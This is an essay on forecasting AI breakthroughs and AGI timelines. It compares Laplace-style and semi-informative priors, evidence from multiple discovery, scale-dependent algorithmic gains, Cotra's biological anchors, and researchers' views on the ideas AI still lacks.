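The curve has a heavy tail. Suppose two forecasters both predict a median wait of nine years, but one knows the rate and the other has inferred it from nine years of waiting. The first puts the chance of a wait of more than 81 years at 1 in 512, and the second puts it at 1 in 10. The second forecaster's mean wait is infinite, because waiting can never quite rule out very low rates, which imply extremely long waits.

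When the rate is unknown, the time that has already passed also affects the forecast. For any particular rate, the wait is still memoryless. But each year without a breakthrough is evidence that the rate is low, so the forecaster's expected wait gets longer. Similarly, someone who had never seen a die might start to suspect, after twenty throws without a six, that it has no six on it.

### Nine years since the transformer

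Scott Alexander's estimate in *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published in May 2026, comes from this curve. The transformer was then nine years old, so t is 9 and the median wait for something equally revolutionary is another nine years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within three. For an advance as big as deep learning (2010), t is 16, so the median wait is another 16 years, with a 25% chance that it arrives within a little over five. Alexander uses a rule of thumb called Lindy's Law, which says that things that have lasted a long time will probably last about as long again, rather than deriving the curve.

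Alexander argues that the gaps between breakthroughs usually stay about the same as a field ages, because the easy ideas go first but the field also gains researchers. AI has gained researchers unusually fast, so he regards the estimate as an upper limit on the wait.

Other reasonable ways of doing the same calculation give different results, which makes the estimate less solid. Alexander uses only the time since the last breakthrough. Counting from deep learning in 2010 gives 16 years with one later breakthrough, the transformer. If all rates are assumed equally likely at the start, the same method then gives a median wait of about seven more years. Counting from the multi-layer perceptron in 1967 gives 59 years with two later breakthroughs, and a median wait of about 15 more years.

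The starting assumption about the rate matters even more. The Jeffreys prior, which statisticians often use instead of Laplace's even spread, gives more weight to very low rates. The survival curve then becomes the square root of t/(t + s). When t is nine years, the median wait becomes 27 years, and the wait for a 25% chance rises from three years to seven. Both priors are meant to express ignorance, and nothing in the history of AI shows which one a forecaster should use.

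Tom Davidson, who studied such rules at the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), gives a counterexample in *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*. If a new building has been standing for a month, nobody expects it to last only about another month, because people know that buildings last for years. Davidson concludes that Laplace's rule holds only when the main reason for expecting something to continue is how long it has lasted so far. The rule would have had the same problem the day after the transformer's publication, when it would have given even odds of an equally big breakthrough within one more day. It still leaves out things people know about AI research, even though nine years is long enough to make its answer sound sensible.

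### Davidson's forecast of 2021

Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, tried to add some of that knowledge while keeping the idea of repeated trials. He was forecasting AGI itself, whether or not it needs a conceptual breakthrough. His definition also requires that the AI cost no more than a human doing the same task. He imagined a person who went into isolation in 1956, the year of the Dartmouth workshop that founded the field. Once a year this person learns only how much research is going on and whether anyone has built AGI. Davidson asked how likely this person should think it is that AGI will arrive by a given date.

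After the 64 years without AGI from 1957 to 2020, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of AGI in 2021 and a chance of 1 − 65/81, or 20%, by the end of 2036. Davidson rejected this approach because it implies that the scientists at Dartmouth would have had to give AGI a 50% chance in the first year and a 91% chance in the first ten. The ten-year figure also depends on the length of a trial, falling to 83% with two-year trials and rising to 99% with monthly trials.

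Davidson's remedy was to replace the 2 in Laplace's formula with a larger number, m:

chance of success next time = 1/(N + m)

Before any trials, N is zero, so the first one has a 1/m chance of success, which Davidson calls the first-trial probability. This amounts to starting with weights proportional to (1 − p)^(m − 2), which favour small values of p, instead of an even spread. The rest of the derivation is the same. A large m represents the common-sense belief, held before any attempts, that the task will be hard. It also makes the forecast less sensitive to failure. With m = 2, ten failures cut the estimate from 1/2 to 1/12, but with m = 50 they cut it only from 1/50 to 1/60.

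Another setting, which Davidson calls the number of virtual successes, v, controls how fast failures lower the estimate. The full formula is 1/(m + N/v). If a forecaster starts at 1/100 and then sees 100 failures, the estimate falls to 1/200 with v = 1, to 1/1100 with v = 0.1, and only to 1/110 with v = 10. Davidson found values between 0.5 and 1 the most reasonable and mostly used 1, which gives the simpler formula above.

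To choose m, he looked at four reference classes and asked what each suggests about the chance of success in the first year.

| Reference class | Davidson's reasoning | First-trial probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious but feasible technology that a serious scientific field is trying to build | Fields like this often succeed within decades, so AGI deserves at least a 5% chance in its first 50 years | At least 1/1000 | Most |
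| Technology that transforms work and society | There are only two good examples, the Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | At most about 1/100 | Some |
| Other exciting technologies that scientists are working towards | The same reasoning, applied to all of them, should not predict a flood of successes | At most about 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | AGI may depend on a deep insight, as a proof does | About 1/170 | Least |

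The most important class is also hard to measure. Davidson listed eleven past successes, with a median completion time of 75 years, but acknowledged that a list of successes is a biased sample. For the second class, he assumed that transformative inventions are more likely in years of faster technological progress. Without this assumption, two cases in 10,000 years would imply a tiny chance. He settled on a range from 1/1000 to 1/100, with a central value of 1/300.

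The forecaster must also choose a start date. Davidson mostly used 1956, but he also tried 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to a human brain's became affordable, and 5000 BC, on the theory that people have always tried to automate their work. With m = 300, moving the start from 1956 to 2000 raises the chance of AGI by 2036 only from 4.2% to 4.8%, while starting in 5000 BC cuts it to 0.22%. That last figure gives every year equal weight. When Davidson gave less weight to years with little economic or technological progress, it rose to about 3%.

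Finally, a trial can be defined by growth in research effort instead of by calendar year. Research fields typically grow by about 4% a year, so Davidson counted each 4% increase in the number of AI researchers as one trial. He estimated that their number was growing by 11% a year, which means nearly three trials a year. Under this definition, each doubling of the total research effort to date has the same chance of success. Every doubling takes more work than the last, so the definition allows for ideas getting harder to find. If a field's effort grows exponentially, it has a constant number of trials per year, much as Alexander supposes.

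In the third definition, one trial is a 20% increase in compute. Davidson chose this figure because an OpenAI analysis of image recognition suggested that 1% more researchers helped about as much as 5% more compute. He also tried comparisons with biology, including one in which AGI has a 50% chance of existing by the time developers have used as much compute on one system as a human brain uses in its first 30 years.

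| What counts as a trial | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| A calendar year | 1% | 4% | 9% |
| Growth in researchers | 2% | 8% | 15% |
| Growth in compute | 2% | 15% | 22% |
| All combined, AGI by 2036 | 1% | 8% | 18% |
| All combined, AGI by 2100 | 5% | 20% | 35% |

The first three rows also give the chance of AGI by 2036. For the central combined estimate, Davidson gave each definition a starting weight of 30% and gave 10% to the possibility that AGI can never be built. He then reduced the weight of any version that had assigned a high probability to AGI before 2020. The resulting forecast is very spread out. In Epoch AI's summary, the chance of AGI reaches 10% around 2044, and the median date is after 2100.

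Some of the inputs are out of date. The central estimate was based on the assumption that spending on compute for the largest AI system would reach $1 billion by 2036 and then stop rising. That looks low now that individual companies need tens of billions of dollars for data centres, even though they don't use all of that capacity for one system.

### The same calculation at the end of 2026

Updated to the end of 2026, the calendar-year version has 70 failed years, so N = 70. With m = 300, the chance of AGI in 2027 is 1/370. The chance of ten more failed years is 369/370 × 370/371 × … × 378/379 = 369/379, which leaves a 2.6% chance of AGI by the end of 2036. Other values of m give very different answers.

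| First-trial probability | Chance of AGI in 2027–2036 |
|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 12.3% |
| 1/50 | 7.8% |
| 1/100 | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 0.9% |
| 1/3000 | 0.3% |

If the number of researchers kept growing by 11% a year, counting that growth instead of years would roughly double the central figure, to about 5%. These numbers are still far below current expert forecasts. The LEAP panel's median answers from spring 2026 imply a chance of about 20% by 2039, and Kokotajlo's group gave its own milestone a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028.

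The gap arises because the person in isolation learns only that six more years have passed without AGI, and so becomes slightly more pessimistic. With m = 300, the formula gave a chance of 1/364 for 2021, and it gives 1/370 for 2027. The person doesn't hear about ChatGPT, reasoning models or coding agents, which all appeared between those dates.

Davidson meant the result as a starting point for a forecast, which people should adjust for what they know about present systems. In 2021 he thought this adjustment would lower the chances of AGI in the next few years, because the AI of the time was so far from it. Most forecasters would now adjust upward.

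The adjustment can be large. Suppose, as an invented example, that the progress of 2025 and 2026 is 20 times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2036 as in one where it doesn't. The odds of 10 to 369 then become 200 to 369, and the probability rises from 2.6% to about 35%. People will disagree about the factor of 20, but whichever factor they choose will affect the result more than the seventy years of failure.

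### Objections and replies

The most obvious objection is that years of research are not independent trials with a constant chance of success. Researchers build on earlier work, so success in 1957 was practically impossible, and the chance must have changed since. Davidson discussed this with two of his reviewers, Alan Hájek and Jeremy Strasser. Another reviewer added that events outside research could also change the chance, such as a government hostile to AI or a war to stop a rival from getting AGI first.

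Davidson has three replies. Forecasters can start counting only once success has become possible. They can also use models with several required steps, and he found that these give yearly chances within a factor of two of the simple version after a few decades, as long as nobody claims to know how many steps remain. The third, more general reply is to set trials aside and treat the formula as a curve showing how much total effort AGI might take. He argues that a different curve would give similar results if it reflected the same beliefs about how hard AGI is and how much to learn from failure.

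His own figures largely support this. With a first-trial probability of 1/300, the formula gives a 4.2% chance of AGI by 2036. The chance is 5.2% if the yearly probability is known to be exactly 1/300, so that past failures don't change the estimate, and 5.3% if the probability is spread evenly over the years. But when Davidson kept the formula and raised the first-trial probability from 1/3000 to 1/50, the chance rose from 0.52% to 12%. The choice of first-trial probability matters far more than the choice of curve, although at 1/100 the curve starts to matter too, with estimates between 8.9% and 16%.

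Davidson calls the argument inconclusive because he tried only a few alternatives. It also works only for a forecaster who claims not to know how close AGI is. Someone who thinks AGI will probably arrive between 2050 and 2070 cannot express that with Davidson's formula.

If this reply is right and several different curves lead to nearly the same forecast, then the forecast is not evidence that breakthroughs arrive at random. It mostly reflects Davidson's judgement of how hard AGI looked in 1956.

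The second main objection is to that judgement. One reader called the first-trial probability useless, arguing that there was never a clear-cut first trial and that its chance of success was no guide to later ones. Davidson concedes that all his arguments for particular values are fairly weak, and thinks that reasonable people could differ from him by a factor of three or more in either direction. He argues that using a few imperfect reference classes is better than using none. That seems right for somebody with no other evidence, but a factor of three either way changes the 2.6% estimate for the next ten years to anything from about 1% to 6%.

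A related worry is that the method would give a sizeable probability to anything people have long wanted, such as the philosopher's stone. Davidson answers that the inputs would be different, because no serious scientific field is trying to turn lead into gold by magic, people have been failing at it for much longer, and experts think it impossible. General intelligence, by contrast, is known to be possible because the human brain has it. This is a fair answer, but the difference in probability again comes entirely from the inputs.

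The economist Robin Hanson, in his *Review of "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"* (2020), feared that the framework leaves out too many important details. If the real probability is concentrated around some future date, while the model's curve falls from the start, the two will differ most in the early years. Hanson would therefore trust such a simple model more for a median than for a low percentile. Davidson's headline result, an 8% chance by 2036, is a low percentile. The objection applies less to Alexander's median of nine years, but it does apply to the 25% chance within three years.

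Alexander's essay also gives a reason to doubt that the rate is constant. He argues that the leading laboratories have little reason to gamble on a new paradigm while scaling still works. If scaling stalled, they would spend a few months trying out the proposals they already have. If so, the arrival rate is low now and would jump once laboratories needed a new idea, and the nine years since the transformer would be a poor guide to how long they would then have to wait.

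## The view that breakthroughs come when their preconditions are ready

On the maturation view, most breakthroughs come soon after their preconditions are in place. An idea may depend on something that doesn't exist yet, such as a faster computer. Once its preconditions exist, so many people are in a position to have the idea that somebody soon will. The arrival rate then climbs steeply, so on this view a forecaster should watch the preconditions and pay little attention to how long the field has waited.

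### Discoveries made more than once

The main historical evidence is multiple discovery, where two or more people or groups make the same discovery independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 cases. Four astronomers discovered sunspots in 1611. Carl Scheele and Joseph Priestley both discovered oxygen in 1774. Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed their descriptions of a telephone within hours of each other in 1876.

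Ogburn explained such cases by the existing inventions that people could build on. The aeroplane needed a light, powerful engine, and steam engines were unsuitable. Once boats and steam engines existed, somebody was very likely to combine them. Ogburn also argued that when only one person makes a discovery, this doesn't show that others couldn't have made it, because nobody has a reason to reinvent something that is already widely known.

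The best-known version of this idea comes from the sociologist Robert Merton (1963). In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough researchers are paying attention to the problem. He noted that the theory was itself a multiple discovery, since Macaulay, Comte, Engels and many others had come upon it. Merton still allowed for genius. He held that if a great scientist had never lived, others would eventually have made the same discoveries, but it would have taken a group of them.

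Merton listed 264 multiples, which are discoveries made independently by more than one person. If several people independently reach the same result within a few years, their shared circumstances probably explain the timing better than anyone's special talent does. The discovery would have come at about the same time without any one of those people.

### A thousand people and a thousand apples

In 1963 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price offered a simple model of these numbers. A tree has 1,000 ripe apples, and 1,000 blindfolded people each reach up and grab one at random. Some apples end up with several hands on them, and others with none.

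Any one person misses a given apple with probability 999/1000. The chance that all 1,000 people miss it is 0.999 multiplied by itself 1,000 times, or about 37%. More generally, if the average number of hands per apple is m, the share of apples that exactly k people grab is very close to the Poisson formula:

share = m^k × exp(−m) / k!

Here k! means k × (k − 1) × … × 1, and m is 1. The last column below gives the number of discoverers in Merton's cases.

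| People who grab the apple | Share of apples | Expected out of 1,000 | Merton's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 368 | unknown |
| 1 | 36.8% | 368 | not counted |
| 2 | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| 3 | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| 4 | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| 5 | 0.3% | 3 | 6 |
| 6 or more | 0.06% | 0.6 | 11 |

The match is good for two, three and four discoverers but poor at the bottom of the table. Merton had two cases with nine discoverers each, and the formula gives only about a 1 in 1,000 chance of even one such case. The totals also agree, at 264, but that means little because nobody knows how many apples were on the tree.

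Price's model is hard to reconcile with the view that a discovery is inevitable once it is ripe. Every apple on the tree is ripe, yet more than a third remain after everyone has had a turn. Of the apples picked, 58% are each chosen by only one person.

The psychologist Dean Keith Simonton made this into a general argument for chance. If many people might make a discovery and each has only a small probability of doing so, such as 100 people with a 1% chance each, the number of discoverers follows the Poisson formula. If circumstances made the discovery nearly certain for anyone with the right training, such as ten people with a 90% chance each, there should usually be nine or ten discoverers and almost never one or two. But double discoveries are by far the most common kind on the historical lists. Simonton's list of 579 multiples, published in 1979, had 449 doubles, 104 triples and 26 cases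 with more discoverers. A Poisson formula with a mean of 0.82 predicts about 432, 118 and 29.

The sociologists Augustine Brannigan and Richard Wanner tested rival models on such lists in 1983. They objected that Simonton's model ignores the effect of publication. When somebody publishes a discovery, others stop looking for it, so each discovery should make a repeat of it less likely. Brannigan and Wanner adjusted the Poisson formula to allow for this, got a better fit, and thought the result supported maturation more than pure chance. Simonton replied that the adjusted model was still a chance model.

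These lists probably can't settle the matter. In 1986 Simonton simulated six versions of the process. In some, scientists told each other about successes or failures, and in others the probability of success varied. All six produced the same distribution of double, triple and larger multiples. They differed in how many possible discoveries nobody made, which historians can't count.

More recent data also cast doubt on the simple Poisson formula. *Is Science Inevitable?* (2025) compares four collections, including Merton's, Simonton's later collection of 1,434 cases, and 624 breakthroughs that a language model identified in a large database of papers. A power law, which allows for far more cases with many discoverers, fits them better. One likely reason is that some discoveries are much easier or more appealing than others, so many more researchers pursue them. Another is that historians search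 harder for rival claimants when a discovery is famous.

### What multiples can prove

The economist Matt Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that a list of multiples shows that independent discovery can happen but not how often, because the people who compiled the lists looked only for multiples. Studies that start from all the work in a field find much lower rates. In a 1966 survey of 1,947 academics, 1.2% said that somebody had beaten them to the result of their current project. If they were on average halfway through, the chance over a whole project was about 2.5%. Structural biologists record nearly all their protein models in one database, often before publication, and 2.9% of the proteins in it involved a multiple discovery. For American patents, the figure was about 0.02%.

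Clancy uses these rates to ask what would happen if the original discoverer gave up. If there is a 2–3% chance each year that somebody else publishes the idea, there is a 54–67% chance that nobody will have done so after 20 years. So most discoveries don't look inevitable, at least within a working lifetime.

Important ideas do better, because more people chase them. The most popular group of related proteins drew almost 50 times as many submissions as the typical one. If an idea has a 10% chance of discovery each year, the chance that it stays undiscovered for 20 years falls to 12%. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) reports on 80 papers from a collection of Nobel Prize-winning work, of which 34 explicitly mentioned an independent co-discovery. (The researchers labelled another 30 as simultaneous, but in those cases the same authors had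 published one finding in several papers, which has nothing to do with ripeness.)

Even with a 10% chance of discovery each year, the timing would depend a lot on luck. An idea that became possible today would have a median wait of about six and a half years. The need for preconditions to mature would explain why nobody could have had the idea in 1950, but a forecaster who knew exactly when it became possible would still face an 80% interval of roughly one to 22 years after that date.

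Rates of multiple discovery also depend on how fast news travels. Suppose that researchers working on a ripe problem would solve it about once a year on average if they never heard of each other's results. If news takes three years to reach everyone, there is a 95% chance that somebody repeats the discovery before hearing of it. If it takes three months, the chance is 22%, even though the problem is just as ripe. A low rate of multiples in modern science could therefore partly reflect fast communication, and Clancy's 20-year figures may be too pessimistic.

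However, the discoverers may not be as independent as the theory needs. Ione (1999), in *Multiple Discovery*, describes scientists as members of a community whose discoveries grow out of constant exchange. Even a hint that something works can influence other researchers. OpenAI announced its first reasoning model in September 2024, and two Chinese companies, DeepSeek and Moonshot, published their own methods for training such models in January 2025. Both companies knew by then that such models were possible, so this apparent multiple discovery was not fully independent.

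Merton himself raised a further problem, which is that historians know who made a discovery but usually not how many people tried and failed. Nobody can therefore say how many researchers a problem needs before a solution becomes likely. Merton concluded that funding only one project on a hard problem, to avoid "wasteful duplication", could mean that nobody solves it for a long time. Clancy gives an example from mathematics during the Cold War, when American and Soviet researchers had little contact. The American mathematician Persi Diaconis had been stuck on a problem for 20 years and had asked everyone in the United States who might know the answer. Soviet mathematicians had done a lot of work on such problems. American mathematics had enough knowledge and talent, but too few people working on that subject.

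### Old ideas that needed bigger computers

Some of AI's central ideas existed for decades before they were very useful, which is good evidence for maturation. One is backpropagation, the standard way of training a network with several layers. It works backwards from the error in the network's output to calculate how much each connection contributed, so that a program can adjust them all. Backpropagation was also a multiple discovery. Paul Werbos described it for neural networks in 1974, and David Parker, Yann LeCun and a group around David Rumelhart each arrived at it in the mid-1980s.

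In 1989 LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a network to read handwritten digits. The network had fewer than 10,000 adjustable numbers, or parameters, and learned from 7,291 images in about three days on a workstation. In 2012 a group in Toronto used the same basic method to train AlexNet, the network that convinced many researchers of the power of deep learning. AlexNet had 60 million parameters and learned from 1.2 million labelled photographs in five or six days on two graphics chips.

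More compute or more data alone would not have been enough. A network with 10,000 parameters is too small to store what distinguishes a thousand kinds of object. One with 60 million parameters has enough room but, if trained on only a few thousand pictures, can memorise them and then fail on new ones. The chips existed because people wanted better video games, and the photographs came from the web. A researcher in 1989 could not have produced either through better ideas about backpropagation.

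AlexNet is an imperfect example because its designers also used newer ideas, including a simpler kind of unit that made deep networks faster to train and a method of randomly switching units off to reduce memorisation. But these ideas were easy to test once the hardware was available, and researchers found them within a few years of starting to train large networks on graphics chips, which is roughly what we would expect if the maturation view were correct.

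### Gains that depend on scale

If ideas have to wait for computing power, they should become more valuable as computing power grows. Until recently, most estimates of algorithmic progress instead treated a better method as a fixed multiplier, so that a method that halves the computing power needed to train a small model also halves it for a large one. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho and colleagues considered whether newer methods improve faster with scale, but concluded from published results that the effect was negligible. They estimated that better algorithms had made training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

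Gundlach and colleagues tried to find out where this factor came from. They removed improvements from a small modern transformer one at a time and measured how much extra compute it then needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the improvements cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. All the improvements they tested, including the switch from the older LSTM design, together cut it by less than a factor of ten at small scale. Adding generous estimates for things they didn't test, such as better data, still brought the total to less than 100, which left a factor of at least 290 unexplained.

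Their explanation is that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with scale. Suppose the reducible part of a model's error falls in proportion to C^(−a) for one method and C^(−b) for a better one, where C is the compute used in training and b is larger than a. To match the better method trained with compute C, the older one needs compute proportional to C^(b/a). The better method's advantage is the ratio of the two amounts, which grows in proportion to C^(b/a − 1). If a and b were equal, the exponent would be zero and the advantage would be a fixed multiplier, as the earlier estimates assumed.

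Gundlach and colleagues put the transformer's advantage at about 77 times at 2017 compute levels. For 2023, they multiply their extrapolated gain of about 350 times by 3.7 for the Chinchilla correction and 2.6 for everything else, for a total of about 3,360 times. The earlier estimate was still 6.5 times as large. The transformer and the Chinchilla correction still accounted for most of the gains (on a logarithmic scale) when the researchers varied the difference between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

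On these results, much of what looks like a steady flow of new ideas could be a few old ones becoming more valuable as compute grows. A forecaster who extrapolates "algorithmic progress" may therefore be extrapolating spending on chips. The compute used for notable models has risen about 4.1-fold a year, and each increase raises the transformer's measured advantage over the LSTM. Gundlach and colleagues show that if developers kept training ever larger models of one modern design, its measured advantage over the LSTM would grow by about 63% a year, even if nobody invented anything. Its advantage over an ordinary transformer would stay at a factor of two.

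*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) offers a formula for an extreme version of this:

capability = min(A, T) × T

T is training compute, and A is the quality of available algorithms. With A = 10 and T = 3, capability is 3 × 3 = 9. Raising A to 100 makes no difference, because there isn't enough compute for the better algorithms to help. If T rises to 10, capability is 100, and an A above 10 helps only once T goes higher still. Under this formula, a sudden increase in good ideas, even from automated research, would achieve little until training compute also increased.

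The same paper calls Gundlach and colleagues' evidence conclusive, which seems too strong for experiments on such small models. It also suggests another explanation for their finding, which is that researchers may have found ideas that work best at large scale *because* the field was scaling up. If compute had stopped growing in 2015, they might have worked on methods suited to small machines and found some good ones. If this explanation is right, compute influenced which ideas researchers looked for but wasn't a precondition for progress in general. That would weaken the maturation view, since a shortage of compute might affect which breakthroughs arrive more than how many.

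### A date from a computing threshold

Ajeya Cotra's 2020 "biological anchors" report, written at Open Philanthropy, is the best-known attempt to predict a date from when the preconditions will be ready. Cotra was forecasting transformative AI, meaning AI with effects comparable to those of the Industrial Revolution. She estimated when somebody would be able to afford enough compute to train such a system, and assumed that the necessary ideas would exist by about that time.

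The first step is to estimate how much compute the training would take with the methods of 2020. Nobody had trained such a system, so Cotra based her estimates, called anchors, on the brain and its evolution. The lowest anchor is the computation a person's brain performs by the age of 30. A brain might perform the equivalent of 10^15 operations a second, and 30 years is about 10^9 seconds, which gives about 10^24 operations. The highest anchor, about 10^41, is a guess at all the computation that nervous systems performed during evolution. Cotra gave most of the weight to anchors in between, which estimate the compute needed to train a neural network about as large as a brain. She reserved 10% of the weight for the possibility that even the highest anchor was too low.

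The next step is to estimate how quickly developers will approach the threshold. Better algorithms lower the requirement, cheaper chips make each operation less expensive, and companies become willing to spend more. A simplified version with round numbers shows how this gives a date:

1. Training needs 10^32 operations with 2020 methods. Better algorithms halve this every two and a half years, so by 2025 it is 2.5 × 10^31.
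2. In 2025 a developer spends $1 billion on one training run and gets 4 × 10^26 operations. That is too little by a factor of about 60,000, or 16 doublings.
3. Algorithms and chip prices each contribute 0.4 doublings a year from then on, and spending, which doubles every two years, contributes 0.5. That makes 1.3 doublings a year.
4. Sixteen doublings take about 12 years, so the threshold falls in 2037.

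If the true requirement is 1,000 times higher, reaching it takes ten more doublings, which moves the date only to about 2045. Growth rates matter more. If compute for the largest runs grows 4.1-fold a year, as it has for notable models, and algorithms improve 2.8-fold a year, as Ho and colleagues estimate, the original threshold of 10^32 is reached in 2028. With the slower 2.1-fold rate of algorithmic improvement that Gundlach and colleagues found, it is reached in 2029.

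Cotra's full calculation used a wide range of requirements and gave a median of about 2050. In 2022 she moved her own median to about 2040. The calculation above suggests that the report's growth-rate assumptions were its weakest part and made its dates too late.

The main criticism is about the threshold itself. In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher known for his warnings about AI, argued that the brain's use of computation is almost no guide to how much an AI needs, because the two would work in different ways. He thought that the right ideas might make AGI possible with far less compute than the anchors imply, and that without those ideas even enormous amounts might not be enough. The roboticist Hans Moravec had made a similar forecast from the brain in 1988, when he estimated its computing power and expected machines to match it by about 2010.

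The largest training runs passed 10^24 operations in 2022, and transformative AI did not follow. This counts against the model's lowest anchor, if taken literally, though Cotra gave that anchor little weight. It is only weak evidence against the higher ones. The model is still useful because its preconditions are numbers that people can check, which isn't true of most versions of the maturation view. But it covers only the preconditions that are easy to count. A forecaster who thinks AGI needs a conceptual breakthrough has to add a separate estimate for that.

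### Precursors in the research literature

Earlier ideas are also a precondition, and some researchers have tried to measure them directly. *Explainable Forecasting of Scientific Breakthroughs from Concept Network Dynamics* (Maillart, Chataing and colleagues, 2026) starts from the theory that a breakthrough combines ideas that nobody had properly connected before. If so, we should be able to see those ideas moving closer together before the breakthrough.

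Their data come from OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research publications that tags each work with concepts from a fixed list. They took the concepts related to quantum computing and drew a network for each year from 1990 to 2023. They linked two concepts if enough papers mentioned both that year, with a minimum of two papers in the early 1990s and seven in 2023.

A machine-learning model then estimates, first, the probability that a given pair of concepts will be linked one to five years later and, second, how many papers will mention both if they are. Its inputs are 59 measurements of the network, not the text of the papers. One of the most useful is a count of the neighbours that two concepts share. Neighbours with few links count for more, because sharing one is stronger evidence that the two concepts will be linked.

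The researchers repeated the test in robotics, advanced materials and neural implants, training on earlier years and forecasting links for 2022 and 2023. They measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen linked pair above a randomly chosen unlinked one. Guessing scores 0.5. The model scored between 0.954 and 0.967 in all four fields for every forecast from one to five years ahead. The second stage was less precise, with a typical error in quantum computing of 57% at one year and 82% at five.

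These scores are impressive, but predicting links is easier than forecasting breakthroughs. As few as seven papers in a year that mention the same two concepts can count as a link. At longer distances, the most useful clue was whether the link already existed, so part of the model's success comes from predicting no change. When links are rare, a model can also score highly and still raise many false alarms. For example, if 1 pair in 1,000 formed a link, and the model caught 90% of these but wrongly flagged 10% of the rest, fewer than 1 in 100 of its alarms would be correct.

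Maillart and colleagues forecast what they call structural precursors. The largest gap, which they acknowledge, is that they have not yet tested whether the links they predict lead to influential work more often than other links do. Some breakthroughs might also not show up as new links. For example, researchers had already combined attention, the transformer's central mechanism, with neural translation by 2014. The transformer's main novelty in 2017 was to leave out the step-by-step processing that earlier networks had used alongside attention, and a map of which concepts appear together is badly suited to detecting the removal of a concept.

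### Recognising ripeness in advance

A sceptic can accept that discoveries have preconditions but doubt that this helps predict them. Historians know that oxygen was ready to be discovered in 1774 because chemists discovered it then. If nobody had found it until 1800, historians could just as easily have pointed to something that chemists lacked before then.

Merton's theory gives its defenders a lot of room for this kind of explanation. *Revolutions in Chemistry* recounts that Merton held that discoveries far apart in calendar time could still count as nearly simultaneous in "social and cultural time", depending on the state of knowledge in each society. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes a principle of hydrostatics that Archimedes found in antiquity and Simon Stevin found again around 1600, and the laws of heredity, which Gregor Mendel published in the 1860s and three botanists rediscovered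 in 1900. *What's in a name?*, an article about a rediscovered idea in biochemistry, objects that ripeness doesn't explain gaps of years or decades. If a gap of hours and a gap of 18 centuries both count as support for the theory, it is hard to see what evidence could count against it.

Gundlach and colleagues warn that in AI, an idea whose value grows with scale may look modest in a small experiment and could even make a small model worse. Researchers would have to spend a lot on compute before they knew they had found anything. An idea as important as the transformer could already be in a published paper that nobody has tested at a large enough scale.

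Defenders of the maturation view can reply that some preconditions are visible beforehand. Using only what was known before the work began, structural biologists could predict fairly well which proteins would attract many competing teams. Anyone can follow the growth of compute, and Cotra wrote down her thresholds before developers reached them. Forecasts of this kind can turn out to be wrong, so they don't depend on hindsight.

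The reply works best when people already know what they are looking for. Clancy finds that ideas which look important in advance have a good chance of being discovered independently by several people, while ideas whose importance becomes clear only later are more fragile. Many laboratories want a method that lets models keep learning after their release and will recognise it when they see it, so its arrival rate is probably high once the preconditions exist. The transformer's importance was less obvious in advance. Its inventors presented it in 2017 mainly as a better way to translate between languages. A careful forecaster in 2016 could have predicted that the largest training runs would soon use far more compute, and perhaps that somebody would find a network design to take advantage of it, but would have had little basis for predicting the year of that discovery.

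## The view that a countable number of ideas is missing

A forecaster who can name what today's AI systems lack seems to have more information than one who knows only how long people have been waiting for AGI. If AGI needs three more ideas and each takes about five years to find, the forecaster can calculate a date and a range around it. Several well-known researchers think that a few ideas are missing, but they disagree about which ones, and hardly any of them will commit to a number.

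### What people think is missing

Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, comes closest to giving a number. In *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on AI’s Next Breakthroughs*, Kantrowitz (2026) quotes him as saying in January that AGI may need "one or two more big breakthroughs". He had in mind continual learning (a model that keeps learning after its release), better memory, more efficient use of the text a model can consider at once, and better long-term reasoning and planning. These are four problems, so he presumably expects one breakthrough to solve several of them, or scaling to solve some.

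Demis Hassabis's forecast date for AGI moved much earlier during 2026. In January he put AGI five to ten years away. In April he said about 2030 in Y Combinator's interview *Demis Hassabis*, and still listed continual learning, long-term reasoning and some aspects of memory as unsolved. By October he expected AGI within two to three years, as Kanchwala (2026) reports in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*.

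It is less clear that his list got shorter. In January he leaned towards thinking that new ideas were necessary, while The AI Corner, a newsletter, puts his odds in the spring at 50/50. At MIT on 3 December he named two main gaps, according to a Chinese transcript, 虎嗅网's *诺奖得主哈萨比斯最新访谈* (2026). The first was consistency, because systems that do very hard tasks still make mistakes on basic ones. The second was originality, and he said that proposing a conjecture like the Riemann hypothesis is often much harder than proving it. He had made the same point about conjectures in January, so he doesn't seem to have raised the bar because AI had just helped to prove the hypothesis.

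Hassabis sets a very high bar for AGI, though. It has to match the best human scientists and artists, and in January he added physical skills. The LEAP panel's definition requires only that AI outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in most work. Somebody using that definition could drop originality from the list, so the number of missing ideas depends partly on the definition of AGI.

Yann LeCun, whose network learned to read handwritten digits in 1989, calls the industry's bet that LLMs will reach human-level intelligence "complete BS" (Brown University, 2026). In French Tech Journal's *LeCun at RAISE*, he argues that LLMs are essentially useless for real-world signals such as video or industrial sensor output. He wants world models, which predict how a situation will develop, including in response to the system's own actions. He left Meta to co-found AMI Labs, which builds them.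 According to The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT*, he left because Meta had spent 2025 chasing its rivals' language models in the belief that scale alone would be enough.

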